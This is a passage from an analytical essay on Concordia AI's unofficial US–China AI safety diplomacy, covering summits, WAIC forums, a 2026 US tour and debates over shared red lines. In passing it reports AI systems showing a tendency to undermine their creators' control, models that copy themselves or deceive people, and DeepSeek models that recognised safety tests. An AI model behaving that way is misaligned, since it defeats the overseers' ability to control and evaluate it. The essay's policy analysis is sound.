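At an unofficial meeting, a professor can admit that his country has no plan for a runaway AI system without committing anyone, whereas a diplomat who said so at an official meeting would be making a concession. The experts on both sides can then tell their own officials what they heard. The go-between chooses the guests and the subject, explains each side's terms to the other, and sometimes gets people to sign a joint statement. As a precedent, Tse cites the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War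 to discuss nuclear weapons. In his Cognitive Revolution interview, recorded in September 2025, he said such talks build trust and help experts work out better proposals for their governments.

### Summits and forums from 2023 to 2026

Tse attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. He later called it a landmark. Governments negotiated the declaration, so he probably had little influence on it. Concordia AI had a more definite part in a scientific report on AI risks that came out of the summit. The countries agreed to nominate experts for the report, which was led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and which Tse compares to the UN climate panel's reports. Ng joined the writing group for the interim version, published in May 2024. A writer in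 that position can make sure that Chinese research is considered, though she does not represent China.

Ministers discussed the interim report at the AI Seoul Summit that month. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited, and Tse spoke in the ministers' session. In his remarks, which Concordia AI published in full, he called for international red lines. He also asked for the interim report's section on dangerous science, which dealt only with biology, to cover chemistry too. The full report, published in January 2025, had a section on biological and chemical attacks, though other reviewers may well have asked for the same change.

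Concordia AI has hosted a safety forum at WAIC in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Speakers at the first included Bengio, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory and three members of a UN advisory body on AI, according to Concordia AI. In 2025 it added a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, run with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. Workshop participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it, which makes frank talk easier but leaves outsiders unable to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

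Just before the 2025 conference, Tse took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by senior computer scientists from China and North America. He signed its Shanghai Consensus, as did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The signatories wanted developers to give assurances that their systems are safe, and countries to commit to verifiable red lines. They also warned that some existing systems had shown a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI pointed out that the group's earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future.

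The 2026 conference was more political. Xi Jinping gave the keynote, and DigiChina's *Forum* described his presence as a sign of how much the government cared about AI. At Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum on 19 July, speakers including Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, discussed subjects such as open-weight models and AI systems that improve themselves. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026), a report for Chinese state television, counted more than 20 experts and five new research outputs, including technical tools and emergency plans, and said the outputs made up a complete system for managing AI safety. That is much too generous, because Concordia AI can't require any company or ministry to use them.

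Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

### The autumn 2026 visit to the United States

In autumn 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI toured the United States. According to Maxwell, who relies on a Politico report of 18 November, the delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and appeared at events around the UN General Assembly. Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of countries coordinating to slow the development of more powerful systems.

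According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. A year earlier, the host of Cognitive Revolution had returned from another Berkeley conference struck by how many arguments there, including those of technical staff at leading developers, rested on the assumption that China would never slow down. The researchers' questions were sensible, since someone who knows the Chinese laboratories can at least test that assumption.

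The visit came at an awkward time. By mid-November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly begun investigating such use. OpenAI still received the delegation, and Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's request for comment.

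At the tour's briefings, a number of American researchers heard about Chinese safety work from people based in Beijing. No agreement or joint statement from the tour has become public.

### What Tse and Ng say about catastrophic risk

Tse has not strictly ranked the dangers in his main public statements, and his emphasis has changed. In Seoul he cited the Bletchley Declaration's concerns about disinformation, cyberattacks and biological risks, and added AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. By September 2025 his examples of what red lines should prevent were the spread of weapons of mass destruction and AI that replicates or improves itself until people can no longer understand or control it. In July 2026 he talked mostly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. "The threat landscape is evolving rapidly," he said in Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum,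 Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. He attributed the fear that misuse was outpacing society's defences to experts at the conference.

Tse's proposal has hardly changed. He argues from the precautionary principle that countries should prepare before they have proof, because nobody knows how fast AI will progress and the stakes are very high.

1. Define shared red lines for what AI models can do and how they behave.
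2. Test continuously for early signs that a model is approaching one, and share the most relevant results between countries and companies.
3. Agree in advance on what happens when a model crosses a threshold, such as compulsory human oversight or further safety research until the developer can show that the model is safe.

If a laboratory found that its new model could copy itself to other computers, under Tse's plan it would already know that other countries regard this as a warning sign, whom to tell, and which precautions to take. At present the laboratory would have to improvise, and foreign governments might learn of the problem from a leak.

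Verification is the weak point, as Tse's own criticism of a rival plan shows. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that great powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Tse objected that nuclear deterrence depends on events everyone can detect, such as a missile launch, while nobody can say which advance in AI would count as a bid for superintelligence. He also thought that threatening a rival's data centres would amount to declaring a willingness to go to war.

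Those are good objections, but the first also applies to his red lines. Shared testing works only for models that a developer chooses to test and report, and a developer with a dangerous secret project would do neither. Even an honest tester can have trouble with a model that recognises the test, as DeepSeek's often did. Neither the Seoul remarks nor the interview explains how one country would check another's results. Red lines could still help companies that want to behave responsibly, and I suspect most of their benefit would come from this at first.

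Tse told Cognitive Revolution that participants in a recent international dialogue had worked on emergency preparedness by going through crisis scenarios, such as a large AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He said the policymakers there were surprised that this could happen within a few years.

He is more favourable to open-weight models than many people who worry about catastrophic risk. He sees "tremendous benefits" in them for both safety and innovation, and would reduce misuse by removing hazardous knowledge from the training data, making safeguards harder to strip out and monitoring the platforms that host the models. He admitted that many of these measures might not work. He also argued that fears of secret Chinese development were unrealistic because China's best models were largely public. But outsiders can learn little from a published model about an unpublished one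 in the same data centre, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, under which it would withhold the weights of some frontier models, weakens the argument further.

Tse said that Chinese companies and officials talk much less than Americans about when human-level AI will arrive. He noted that the government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, which readers can check in the plan itself. He also said that he felt "pretty mainstream" in China as an advocate of international cooperation, but his evidence for this was weaker. It consisted partly of institutions that Concordia AI had itself documented and of conference organisers who put great effort into hosting foreign guests. Such organisers are likely to favour international contact, so we can't infer much from them about opinion in the security services or the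 army.

### Would China slow down if the United States did?

Neither Tse nor Ng has publicly promised that it would. In 2025 Tse made the narrower point that China was not mainly racing towards superintelligence. China might therefore lose less from a slowdown at the frontier, but a government can put applications first and still refuse limits on its best laboratories. Maxwell's account of the 2026 visit includes the Americans' question but no answer from Ng.

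That September, China's foreign ministry responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that called for a slowdown. The ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

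However, Amodei also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips, though he admitted that pacing AI globally would require Chinese cooperation. Beijing was therefore rejecting a slowdown tied to measures against itself, and its response doesn't show how it would treat a reciprocal offer. Tse had raised this problem a year earlier, saying that export controls caused resentment and were perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to cooperation from the Chinese side.

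Xi then visited Washington. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet next by November. Neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, before a two-year break, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the new dialogue their first on AI.

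The incident channel is a small start on emergency response compared with Tse's plan, and the governments announced no shared red lines or exchange of test results. For now, an American who asks Concordia AI about a joint slowdown should expect an informed guess about what might persuade Beijing, not an offer.

### The case against unofficial talks

A group in Beijing can't say everything it thinks, and the 2025 interview gives a mild example. When the host asked how the government controls politically unwelcome content, Tse agreed that there were several layers of control and illustrated them with a rule about medical chatbots in hospitals. The host then avoided naming the historical events he had in mind because, as he told Tse, "you're there and I'm here". Later Tse said he was surprised by how little "governments" were doing about people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, using the plural,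 which avoids singling out any one government. Foreign listeners should expect some criticisms to be missing from his statements, though this doesn't make the statements false.

Critics also doubt that the people who attend such meetings have much power. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological competition, accepts that China has a community concerned with frontier risks but argues that it has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. When the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI risks in September 2026, he began with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and domestic technology, but not slower development. Lee also finds little in the army's public doctrine to suggest that it wants restraint.

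Concordia AI can't compel Chinese companies to act, or even to attend meetings. In July 2026 Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) presents this as a sign of Beijing's growing caution. An American who has had several friendly conversations with Concordia AI could easily overestimate how open the Chinese system as a whole is and how worried people in it are about loss of control.

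McGuire takes a harsher view of the Chinese government in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. If he is right, warm unofficial talks could do harm by persuading Americans to relax that pressure for very little in return. Some people in China distrust American motives. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country's rise. A go-between has to keep the trust of both camps, which is another reason for it to speak carefully.

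### The case for them

The best argument for the talks is that they don't require trust. Thorbecke wants each side to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials make a similar case on grounds of national interest, arguing that talks can teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Concordia AI offers some of this information without any need for spying, and sceptics can check much of it against public documents.

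The value of personal contact is harder to measure, but it could matter a lot in an emergency, when a researcher needs to know whom to call and whether to trust what they say. Americans have sought such contact too. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe going to China as private researchers to discuss loss of control, about two weeks before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. Unofficial visitors can sometimes reach very senior officials. Before the 2025 WAIC, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo.

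There is also technical common ground, since a test for self-replication can work much the same way in Beijing and San Francisco. Tse compares the goal to aviation, where countries with very different politics follow the same safety standards. The comparison makes AI safety look more settled than it is, because engineers agree far more on what makes an aircraft safe. Still, researchers can build shared tests long before governments sign an agreement.

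On balance the talks seem worth having, provided that listeners trust Concordia AI more on some subjects than others. It is a good source on what Chinese laboratories have published and what regulators have written, but a much weaker one on what Xi or the army would accept.

### Evidence of any effect on policy

Tse told Cognitive Revolution that he judges a dialogue partly by whether it covers important subjects nobody had discussed before and whether it produces a consensus document. A dialogue could do well on both measures without changing any government's decisions.

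The evidence of influence on governments is thin. The policymakers' surprise at the cyberattack scenario suggests some learned something, but the account comes from an organiser and names nobody. A more interesting case is China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which called for emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety tests between countries, all close to what Tse had asked for in Seoul 14 months earlier. The plan appeared under the name of WAIC, which he advises, so he had an opportunity to pass on his ideas. But by 2025 such proposals were common among AI safety experts, and the published plan does not credit him.

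The official US–China dialogue is even harder to trace to Concordia AI. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, months before the delegation visited OpenAI, and many other people had urged them to. Concordia AI's work may have helped familiarise some of the officials involved with the subject, but no public record shows that it changed what either government agreed to.
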